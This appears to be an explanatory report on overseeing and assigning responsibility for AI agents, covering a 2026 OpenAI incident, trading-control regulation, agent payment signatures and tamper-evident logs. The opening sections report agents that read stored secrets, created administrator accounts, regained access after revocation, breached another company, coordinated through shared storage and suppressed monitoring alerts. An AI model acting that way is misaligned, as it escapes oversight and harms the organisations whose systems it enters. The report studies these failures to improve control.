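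### How long did it take to stop the agents?

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. During that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and similar secrets from OpenAI's store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. This is a good reason to keep logs and monitoring separate. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

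The cleanup took much longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything involving that family of research models was shut down, but they later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July.

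The incident also shows that revoking credentials can fail if agents still have the means to make more. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but on 19 July agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to give themselves administrator access again. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part and handed their work on to two later generations, which went undetected for weeks. By then, finding the agent that started the incident would have been little help to a responder.

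### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and tools to halt every test of a given type or by a given kind of agent. It plans to define who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

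If the 19 July alert had counted as severe, the rule would have required a pause by about 13:03, before the agents read the store of secrets at 14:43.

The most important change is that under the new rule the test stops when people are unsure, whereas in June it continued. This rule suits a research test but would be reckless for a hospital's network. A research test resembles the laptop in the earlier example more than the payment server, because a needless pause delays some researchers by a day and hardly anyone else notices.

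OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested its own system in retrospect, on a case it already understood. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Responders received an alert two weeks before the breach, traced it to the right test and advised letting the test run, so a late alarm was not the main problem.

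### How much does the case show about control?

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, with help from the research group Redwood. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and their report covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warning in May and the response after 19 July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR itself described the review as limited to particular questions, without a full search for root causes. The account of what OpenAI's staff noticed and decided therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

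METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves. Interviews would be particularly useful because the agents' transcripts can't show why someone thought on 27 June that the test could continue.

People disagree more about what the incident implies for other agents. OpenAI calls it an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time and messages from other agents that led them astray. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, treats it as one of the clearest warnings so far of how people could lose control. The panel, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, defines loss of control as a situation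 in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

The panel gives two explanations in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate cause was that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, describes simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel's more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The controls in this section would be enough, when properly applied, if poor security were the whole explanation. But if the panel is also right about training, they may work for today's agents and fail for later ones that understand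 the controls and plan around them.

OpenAI's own timeline counts somewhat against the idea that the break-in at another company was an outlier. In May, agents in ordinary training were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database. They were also missing files they needed, and they also tried to get around the restrictions or asked other agents for help. The successful break-in may have been rare, but the behaviour that led to it had appeared two months earlier in tasks unrelated to hacking.

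Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's staff had not noticed these cases before the search. Four in 141,000 is about one in 35,000, which is a low rate for a single run, but a company that runs agents on this scale should expect such cases.

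## What do regulators require of the people in charge?

A firm that trades by algorithm in the EU or Britain must by law get a warning to staff within five seconds. It must also decide in advance who watches for warnings and who may authorise a new program. By comparison, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI set itself a target of 30 minutes for warnings to reach staff.

Regulators wrote most of these rules between 2010 and 2018, when trading programs followed fixed strategies. The rules also apply to AI agents because they cover orders and algorithms regardless of the technique a program uses.

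### Three sets of rules

The US Market Access Rule, which dates from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011) requires the broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat an earlier one. In June 2026 the SEC proposed amending the rule, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes the amendments as "conforming" changes that follow from the planned repeal of a different rule.

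The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, is much more detailed than the American rule. It applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading, and Britain kept it in domestic law when it left the EU.

Britain also has the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covers most of the financial sector. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but it must show that they didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The PRA's (2018) supervisory statement on algorithmic trading adds expectations for banks and the largest investment firms. These are not rules, but a bank that ignored them would have trouble defending itself after a loss.

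| | US Market Access Rule | RTS 6 (EU and UK) | UK senior managers regime, with the PRA's expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named? | The chief executive | The trader in charge of each algorithm, and a person whom senior management designates to authorise it | A senior manager for algorithmic trading, and an owner for each algorithm |
| What must they approve? | The controls, in a yearly certificate | Each deployment and substantial update, and a yearly validation report | Each new or amended algorithm |
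| What must they be able to stop? | Orders that exceed preset limits | All of the firm's unexecuted orders, immediately | All trading, which only a person can restart |
| How fast must alerts arrive? | No deadline, but staff must get "immediate" reports of trades | Within five seconds | No deadline, but the firm must check how fast its kill switch works |
| What must the firm test? | The overall effectiveness of its controls, yearly | Algorithms before use, and its systems yearly at twice their recent peak load | Algorithms before use, including a vendor's, and the kill switch |

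The American rule makes one person answerable, the chief executive, who must certify the firm's controls. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, says that periodic tests of those controls are the basis for the certificate. But a chief executive is unlikely to know what a particular algorithm is doing. FINRA partly fills this gap with a separate rule requiring people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it.

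RTS 6 puts the duty on people closer to the algorithm. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk function that doesn't report to that trader. Risk and compliance staff must have "sufficient authority to challenge" the people who run the algorithms. The PRA combines the two approaches. It wants a senior manager's statement of responsibilities to include algorithmic trading, and each algorithm to have owners accountable for its use and performance.

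RTS 6 also lets a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. These conditions are much stricter than the soft warnings that Citigroup's trader could dismiss without anyone else's approval.

Under RTS 6, a firm must be able not only to cancel orders but also to shut an algorithm down "without creating disorderly trading conditions", and it must have another way to manage the positions and orders left behind. The hypothetical firm whose kill switch left it with £8 million of unhedged shares would have had to plan for that. The PRA expects firms to decide in advance who may restart trading. The American rule doesn't mention a kill switch, though a broker that controls the connection can cut it.

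The five-second deadline for alerts does not ensure a fast response. Citigroup's system produced 284 alerts within six seconds, but the selling still went on for almost 14 minutes. RTS 6 sets no deadline for acting on an alert and requires only that the firm act "as soon as possible". The PRA checks how fast the kill switch works, but not how long the firm takes to decide to use it. None of these three requirements limits the total response time, which largely determines the loss.

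The yearly stress test has a similar gap. A firm checks that its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the past six months, and then with twice the highest trading volume. This shows whether the systems can handle heavy traffic, but not whether anyone will notice an algorithm selling the wrong shares. One duty does test people, because firms must periodically check that their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, let staff with enough authority reach each other in an emergency. A similar test might have helped OpenAI, whose early alerts came at weekends.

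The broker of the hypothetical £500 million fund must run controls on the fund's orders, but EU law largely exempts the managers of such funds from the directive behind RTS 6. The person who chose the agent and wrote its instructions may therefore have fewer specific duties than the broker. If the fund manager is a British firm, its senior managers are still personally responsible under the general regime.

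### How well do firms comply?

The most recent systematic evidence is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which assessed ten principal trading firms (firms that trade with their own money) against RTS 6. The FCA read the firms' latest self-assessments and validation reports, requested data and met with them.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and many blocked orders that broke a limit before they left the firm's own computers. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, often starting with small pilot trades. Some required a senior manager to approve even minor changes to an algorithm. Self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018.

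Most of the weaknesses were gaps in staff knowledge or unclear responsibilities. Compliance staff at some firms didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Some firms hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for pre-trade and post-trade controls, and some lists of algorithms left out who was approved to operate them. Some self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, including those on outsourcing and on training for compliance staff.

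The most important finding for agents is that firms using other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's own simulation tests, and some didn't have a good understanding of how those algorithms were developed. RTS 6 makes a firm "fully responsible" for software it buys and requires it to know enough about it to meet its duties. If trading specialists struggle to meet this requirement with conventional algorithms, a firm that rents a language model will find it even harder.

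The review covered only ten firms, a small sample, and the FCA mostly writes "some firms" without giving numbers. It also relied heavily on documents that the firms wrote about themselves. The review had limited consequences. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, states that the regulator used attestations with two of the ten firms. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it has made or will make improvements. By September 2025, the FCA had sent no further data requests.

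Enforcement cases show what regulators punish after a failure. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule. It found that Knight's controls couldn't block orders once the firm had passed its limits, and that the chief executive's yearly certificate was defective because it didn't state that the controls complied with the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. In 2024 the FCA and the PRA together fined Citigroup's London securities firm £61.6 million for the failings behind its mistaken order, more than the $48 million trading loss.

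Those fines fell on the firms. A case about computers rather than trading better illustrates personal responsibility. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. A company in the same group had built and run the system for TSB. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised this supplier adequately.

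A manager who buys an AI agent could easily end up in a similar position, with less influence over the supplier than TSB had. TSB's supplier belonged to the same parent company and had TSB as a major customer. A fund that uses the same model as thousands of other businesses can't expect the AI laboratory's engineers to answer its questions.

### What does an approval cover if the agent changes?

Suppose the vendor replaces the model behind the fund's agent on a Friday night. If the fund's manager had to follow RTS 6 and the update was substantial, the manager would have to run new tests and have the designated person authorise the update before Monday. The manager would also have to record when the change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. If the vendor didn't announce the change, the manager would break the rule without knowing.

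Agents can also change without an update. An agent that keeps notes on past trades, or writes its own small programs, may behave quite differently in June than it did in January. If every new note counted as a substantial update, someone would have to authorise dozens a day, but if none did, the January authorisation would still apply in June to behaviour the person who signed it had never seen.

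A sensible reading is that firms should approve the model version, instructions, tools and limits as one package, and treat a change to any of them as an update. Notes could then accumulate without approval, as long as the firm repeats its tests periodically. This is in line with the PRA's statement that it expects firms to treat any variation of an algorithm as a new one, with separate testing and approval, and not to break a large change into small pieces that each get a lighter review.

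Testing is a more basic problem. RTS 6 requires a firm's development and testing methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". This standard is demanding even for a conventional program, and it is harder to meet with an agent, which may not respond the same way twice. The duty might be impossible to meet if read strictly. A regulator would probably accept thorough testing combined with tight limits, but nobody has said how thorough the testing must be.

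By contrast, the required controls that block orders work almost as well for agents as for older programs, because a limit works the same way whatever produced the order. The Market Access Rule also requires the broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker may let a customer take over certain regulatory checks only if the customer is itself a broker and, according to National Law Review's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5*, is not trading for its own account. An AI company that supplies a trading agent therefore can't also control that agent's limits, though brokers may use independent vendors' tools to run their controls.

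### Do firms still know and control what they use?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument more generally. Regulation holds firms responsible because it assumes they can foresee the risks of what they do and put controls in place. With agents, other companies hold much of the knowledge and control. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it. A company that adapts the model for finance knows a little about both. The bank knows its own business but may never hear about a weakness the developer found.

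Some risks are unknown to everyone in the chain because they appear only when the parts are put together. For example, a developer might reasonably train a model to keep trying when a tool fails, and a broker's software might reasonably report a timeout when it is busy. Together, these behaviors might make the agent send the same order six times. A check for duplicate orders should catch this problem, but others will be less obvious.

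Reed and colleagues studied content platforms and data protection as well as finance. Data protection regulators have refused to accept an algorithm's autonomy as an excuse. In the paper's example, the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of people as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected this. British financial regulation also appears strict, since it requires firms to achieve certain outcomes. But Reed and colleagues point out that once a regulator publishes guidance, a firm that followed it can expect lenient treatment, so the standard in practice becomes something like due diligence.

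The paper also notes that firms have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely. A firm that does so collects evidence of every failure, which a regulator can later use against it, while a firm that hardly monitors its agent can claim that it didn't know. This is a good argument for making monitoring compulsory, as RTS 6 does for trading firms, and for being lenient with those who report their own problems.

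Reed and colleagues discuss finance mainly in terms of general principles and the senior managers regime, and say little about trading controls. Their claim that foresight no longer works is more convincing for an agent that advises customers than for one that trades, because setting hard limits on orders takes less foresight. Microsoft funded the research, although the paper's main recommendation would place more duties on companies like Microsoft.

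### Bringing suppliers within the rules

That recommendation is to extend regulation along the supply chain, and the mildest way to do so is through contracts. The FCA already requires firms that outsource important functions to make sure the supplier discloses developments that could affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues say this led computing suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. They expect AI companies to resist making similar promises about agents, since nobody can predict well enough what an agent will do.

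AI companies could still promise a fund a month's notice of any change to the model, and the right to keep the old version in the meantime, without guaranteeing the agent's behaviour. These terms would help the fund a great deal.

A stronger method is to supervise the suppliers directly. Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test itself against various scenarios, and rehearse its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. The regime seems better suited to an outage than to a model that stays online and trades badly. Most of the large developers are also foreign, and Reed and colleagues warn that foreign governments may object and that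 different countries' rules may conflict.

Regulators would also need a standard for judging an agent's decisions. Reed and colleagues tentatively suggest that the agent should do at least as well as a human in the same situation. British law already holds self-driving vehicles to the standard of a "careful and competent" human driver. With a human standard, courts and regulators could rely on evidence from experienced people.

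This test needs adjusting for agents that work fast. Suppose a careful trader makes one serious mistake in 10,000 orders. At 50 orders a day, that is about one mistake every ten months. An equally careful agent that places 5,000 orders a day will make one every other day. For trading, the test should therefore compare the harm an agent causes over a year with the harm a competent person would cause, rather than compare the quality of each decision. Even that would miss herding, because a hundred identical agents could each pass the test and still crash a market together. The PRA touches on this in one line of its statement, where it expects a bank's risk managers to deal with the concentration that arises when the bank's counterparties use similar strategies.

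### What are reasonable steps for a senior manager?

Britain's regulators have started to ask how personal responsibility should work when agents make decisions. The FCA's board commissioned a review from Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director. According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the FCA published it on 6 July. The review makes recommendations to the board and has no legal force. It covers retail financial services, and JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* reports that its terms excluded wholesale markets except where they affect retail customers. Its discussion of senior managers is still relevant to trading firms because the same regime applies to them.

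Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports the review's position that the senior managers regime works well where AI helps a person decide, but that greater autonomy makes it harder to identify who was responsible and harder for that person to keep meaningful control. Reed and colleagues quote the review on a potential gap between what an AI decides and the regulator's ability to find a responsible party.

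Law firms differ on how soon the FCA will close this gap. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman says that the regime will stay the same, but expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI. It adds that the FCA was expected to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. In *The Mills Review*, CMS stresses that the review doesn't try to resolve what "reasonable steps" means for autonomous AI, and CMS doesn't expect the coming reforms of the regime to do so either.

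Until somebody decides a case, a senior manager has to work out reasonable steps from the existing texts. For the fund's agent, they might include:

- approving a specific version of the agent, with limits that software outside it enforces;
- getting notice of changes to the model, or blocking the agent when its version number changes;
- naming a person who can stop it without asking anyone, and timing a drill;
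- reading a regular sample of its trades, including the orders that the controls rejected.

A manager who had done all this would have a strong defence if a loss still occurred, but one who had only a vendor's assurance that the agent was safe would be in much the same position as TSB's former executive.

The US has no equivalent regime, and the open questions there concern brokers. In a June letter to the SEC, two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked what liability AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors, and whether a broker's duties change when a customer brings an agent from another company. Under the Market Access Rule those duties probably don't change, since the rule covers access for "a customer or any other person" and makes no exception for orders that software wrote. The rule also limits access to people and accounts that the broker has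 authorised in advance, so brokers may want "know your agent" checks on the software as well. But the rule mostly protects the broker and the market, so an agent that stays within the account's limits can lose all of a customer's savings without breaching it.

### What do general AI laws add?

Regulators require less of the people in charge than one might expect. The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is close to the five tests. A high-risk system's design must allow the people overseeing it to understand what it can and can't do, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and use a stop button or something similar to halt it in a safe state. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias.

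These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act, which names the high-risk uses, includes assessing whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life or health insurance, but not trading. The Act therefore requires a stop button for an agent that decides on a £5,000 loan but not for one that trades £20 million of shares.

The answer is less clear for network agents. Annex III covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, which could include an agent that controls fire alarms in a cloud provider's data centre. But the Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so the hypothetical agent that blocks suspicious accounts would fall outside Annex III too.

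In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

The AI Act places duties on deployers as well as developers. According to Reed and colleagues, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, check the quality of input data and keep logs. They must also suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses a risk, and Reed and colleagues read this duty as absolute. The Act is stricter here than RTS 6, under which a trading firm has to judge for itself when to stop an algorithm.

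Developers of general-purpose models, including the language models inside most agents, have separate duties. They must document how they trained and tested the model and give information to companies that build on it. This could help a trading firm somewhat, but Reed and colleagues observe that the information is generic. A developer can describe a model's known weaknesses but not how they will affect a particular bank's trading desk.

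For network agents, EU cybersecurity law probably matters more than the AI Act. Under the NIS2 directive, the management of energy companies, cloud providers and many other organisations must approve and oversee measures against cyber risks, and can be held liable for failures. The organisation must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. This deadline is for notifying the authorities, and the directive has no equivalent of the five-second alert.

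Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took a different approach in January 2026, when it published guidance written specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach before deploying it, to assign responsibility among the companies involved, and to identify the points where a person must approve an action. It also recommends checking over time whether that approval still works, which none of the trading rules require. The framework is voluntary and sets no penalties for ignoring it.

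### Should agents have their own rules?

The FCA prefers rules that don't depend on the technology. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes the review's finding that the framework "remains sound" and reports that no special rulebook for AI will follow. In its announcement, the FCA says its focus on principles and outcomes helps it keep up with changing technology. According to CMS, respondents to the review also called for no AI-specific rule changes.

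There is a good case for applying general rules to AI agents instead of writing special ones. The duty to reject erroneous orders has lasted since 2010 without a definition of AI. Detailed rules can become outdated, and Reed and colleagues say that the AI Act requires too much in some places and misses unanticipated risks in others. They also warn that a regulator may end up checking whether a firm has completed its paperwork, which is easier than checking whether the agent is safe. A special rule would also give firms a reason to argue that their program isn't an agent.

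General rules leave a lot to interpretation, and firms bear the risk of guessing wrong. Reed and colleagues argue that this uncertainty makes firms reluctant to spend money on safeguards that might not satisfy the regulator. A senior manager who could lose her career for failing to take "reasonable steps" probably wants to know which steps count. The firms and trade bodies that answer consultations have an interest in flexible rules, so their opposition to new rules is weak evidence that no new rules are needed.

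The choice between special rules and general duties is also less stark than the debate suggests, because RTS 6 is a special rule for one technology that adds to general duties to run a firm properly. The FCA reports that firms comply best with the rule's most concrete part, the pre-trade controls, and less well with vaguer duties such as having staff who understand the algorithms. That may be because installing limits is easier than acquiring expertise, but it suggests that precise requirements can work.

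Regulators could keep the existing rules and add a few precise ones where agents differ from older programs. A change of model or instructions should count as a substantial update, and suppliers should have to announce such changes before they take effect. Firms should also have to measure their whole response time in a drill, including the minutes people spend working out what is happening, and set the agent's limits accordingly. This drill would be worth requiring for conventional algorithms too, since Knight and Citigroup both lost most of their time working out what was happening.

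## How is an agent's act traced to a person, and who answers for it?

The rules for trading firms depend on someone being able to tell which algorithm sent an order and who approved it. Inside one firm, that mostly takes good record-keeping. Tracing an act gets harder when one company builds a model, a second runs an agent on it, and the agent buys something from a third, because each company keeps only part of the record. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a website's operator can see only what an agent did on that site. The deployer can in principle see everything but may choose not to store it to protect its users' privacy.

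### The chain of evidence

Suppose an agent spends £850 of a company's money and nobody remembers asking it to. An investigator who wants to find a person who can explain the purchase has to answer six questions:

- Which agent was it, and which version?
- What had somebody authorised it to do?
- Did it pass the job to other agents, and with what authority?
- What did it do, according to a record that it couldn't edit?
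- Who is its named owner?
- Was its authority still valid, or had it expired or been revoked?

If each answer were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, the investigator would have all six only 74% of the time.

Many of the answers depend on digital signatures. The signer has a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a document to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the document, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed this exact text, but not who that was or whether the text was sensible.

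### One purchase and its signatures

In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), with support from more than 60 payment and technology companies. The protocol calls its signed records "mandates". Details differ between versions, but a purchase made while the customer is away goes roughly like this.

An office manager needs a laptop and is about to board a flight. Her agent drafts an intent mandate: one laptop with 16 GB of memory, for at most £900, returnable, by Friday at six. She reads it on her phone and approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone signs it. The agent finds a laptop for £850. The shop signs the cart, which lists the exact model, price and delivery terms, and the agent accepts the offer under the manager's mandate. Her bank and the card network receive a separate payment record showing that an agent made the purchase and that she wasn't present,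 which the bank can use to judge the risk of fraud.

| Signature | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's, on the intent mandate | Someone who could unlock her phone approved these limits | That the limits describe what the office needs |
| The shop's, on the cart | The shop offered this laptop at this price | That the laptop is good, or that other shops charge more |
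| The agent's, on the purchase | Software with the agent's key accepted the offer under this mandate | That the agent compared the offers well, or that nobody misled it |

The laptop arrives with a German keyboard, which the manager hadn't thought to exclude. Every signature is valid and the purchase is within the mandate. Both would still be true if the shop had hidden text on its page telling agents that this was the best laptop. The signatures prove that the agent was authorized to buy. If it chooses badly, the manager's only protection is the returns condition she set in advance.

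If she had been present, she would have signed the cart itself, which is better evidence because she would have seen the exact model. But then she would have to read each cart, and people often approve such requests without much thought.

Some payments are harder to trace to a person. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay for data and other online services in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. A payment from a digital wallet proves that someone controls the wallet, but identifying the person the agent was acting for requires a further record.

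### When the agent hires other agents

Gong describes a chain in which a bank delegates to an agent, which relies on a model, a data provider, a wallet operator and perhaps another agent. The bank then needs to know whether the first agent had permission and whether every important step stayed within its mandate.

A sensible rule is that authority can only shrink as it passes down the chain. If the office agent asks three others to look for laptops, each should get a mandate that names the one it came from, covers no other purpose and expires no later. The amounts also have to add up. If the original limit is *B* and the sub-agents' limits are *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, then

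*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ ≤ *B*

If a person who wants one laptop gives three agents separate limits of £900, the agents could buy three laptops, all with valid signatures. A shared £900 budget that falls with each purchase is more practical than three limits of £300, which wouldn't buy a laptop.

This works only for delegation that somebody records. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for telling when an agent had created a sub-agent. If the office agent gives its key to another program, the shop still sees only one agent. Keeping the key in hardware that won't release it prevents the agent from sharing it, but the agent could still sign whatever the other program sends it.

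### A log that nobody can quietly change

Companies already have reason to keep the log on a separate system. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

A second precaution makes any later edit visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry in the log, the system stores with it the fingerprint

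*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so changing entry 40 changes every fingerprint from the 40th onwards. The company that keeps the log could still recalculate them all to hide a change. If it sends the latest fingerprint to its auditor every hour, the auditor can detect a change to any entry logged before the last fingerprint was sent.

The log can still be wrong or incomplete. An agent may record a false reason for a purchase, or act through a route the log doesn't cover. The shop's and the bank's own records are useful here because the agent controls neither.

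*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a more elaborate design, in which special hardware signs the logs and a blockchain stores them. Separate parts of the system set the rules, do the work and judge the result. This separation is a good idea because an agent's evaluation of its own work is unreliable. But the paper is a working paper from the foundation that promotes the system, it has not been peer reviewed, and its main case study is only a design.

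### Know your agent

Banks must check who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". "Know your agent" extends the idea to software. Before accepting an order, a shop or bank would check the agent's identity, its owner, what its mandate allows and whether anyone has revoked it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, does part of this by having agents sign their requests, so a shop can tell approved agents from other automated visitors.

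Chan and colleagues proposed three measures. An agent identifier shows others that an agent is involved, and which one. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs record it for later. An identifier covers more than a watermark on text or images because it also applies to what an agent does with outside tools and services. They wanted the measures to cover agents that a company uses only internally, which looks wise after the OpenAI incident, in which none of the agents involved was publicly available. They called for further study of the measures rather than immediate adoption.

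*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a public register. It argues that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person was entitled to grant the permission. For example, an employee with the right password can give an agent a spending limit that the company never allowed the employee to grant.

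The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register every agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. The agent would carry "smart legal instruments", which are contracts and rules that software can evaluate before each act, taking account of the law then in force. Revoking the registration would end the agent's legal authority.

The register is the more convincing part of the proposal. Like a number plate, it would help people find an agent's owner, though it wouldn't prevent bad behaviour. Evaluating the law before each act is much more ambitious. Software can check a spending limit, but many legal duties depend on what is "reasonable", and courts often disagree about that even after months of deliberation. The paper lists a formal threat model, legislation, control of the registry and empirical validation among its open questions.

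### Privacy, cost and stolen identities

Companies can also use an identifier that works everywhere to track people. If the manager's agent showed the same number to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a bank, anyone who combined their records could learn a lot about her. An agent could instead show each business a different number, and the register would reveal the agent's owner only when a court or regulator required it. The register would still hold everyone's names, so a single breach could expose them all. Chan and colleagues also discuss the concentration of power, which is a concern if the companies that issue identifiers can decide whose agents may trade.

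Storing an agent's logs costs little. An agent that makes 5,000 entries a day, at two kilobytes each, produces about 2.5 gigabytes in a working year, which fits on a memory stick. It costs more to check owners, keep the register current and pay people to read the logs. A small shop could hardly afford to investigate each visiting agent, so a card network would probably do it and charge for the service. Even that may cost too much for a £3 purchase, and a small prepaid balance would limit the harm more cheaply.

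Identity theft is harder to deal with, because a thief who steals a key can sign valid mandates. Stronger signatures don't help with this, but it does help to set low limits and short expiry times, make revocation quick, and keep the key in a phone that demands a fingerprint. A valid signature can even hurt the victim if the bank treats it as proof that she approved the purchase, so the rules should let her challenge that conclusion.

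A dangerous agent also has little reason to register, so an identifier scheme affects such agents mainly if others refuse to deal with software that has no identifier. Major US banks have gone further and have been blocking third-party agents from making transactions in customers' accounts, according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, a syndicated Reuters report. This is safe and simple, but it also blocks the honest agents that a register would let through.

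### Whose knowledge counts?

Even a complete record leaves a legal question open when two programs make a deal that no sensible person would have accepted. The best-known case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed many of the orders there. In April 2017, after a password change, the program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders. With so few orders left, the exchange's software flagged some customers who had traded with borrowed money as unable to cover their debts. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at any available price.

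The trading firm B2C2 used a program with a fallback for a nearly empty market, which offered to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each when the market price was about 0.04. The exchange, Quoine, accepted, and B2C2 sold about 309 ether for some 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times their market value. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades.

B2C2 sued and won its claim for breach of contract. Quoine's terms said a filled order was irreversible. Quoine argued that a risk statement on its website, which mentioned cancelling trades at abnormal prices, overrode the terms, but the courts disagreed.

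Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. But no person at B2C2 had known about the trades at the time, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority reasoned that the programs were deterministic, meaning that they did exactly what they were programmed to do. It therefore considered what the programmer knew and intended from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew that an offer at 10 bitcoin could only be accepted by mistake, and whether he meant to exploit that. The court found that he didn't. He had set the price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The majority also thought the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

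Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have let the reversal stand.

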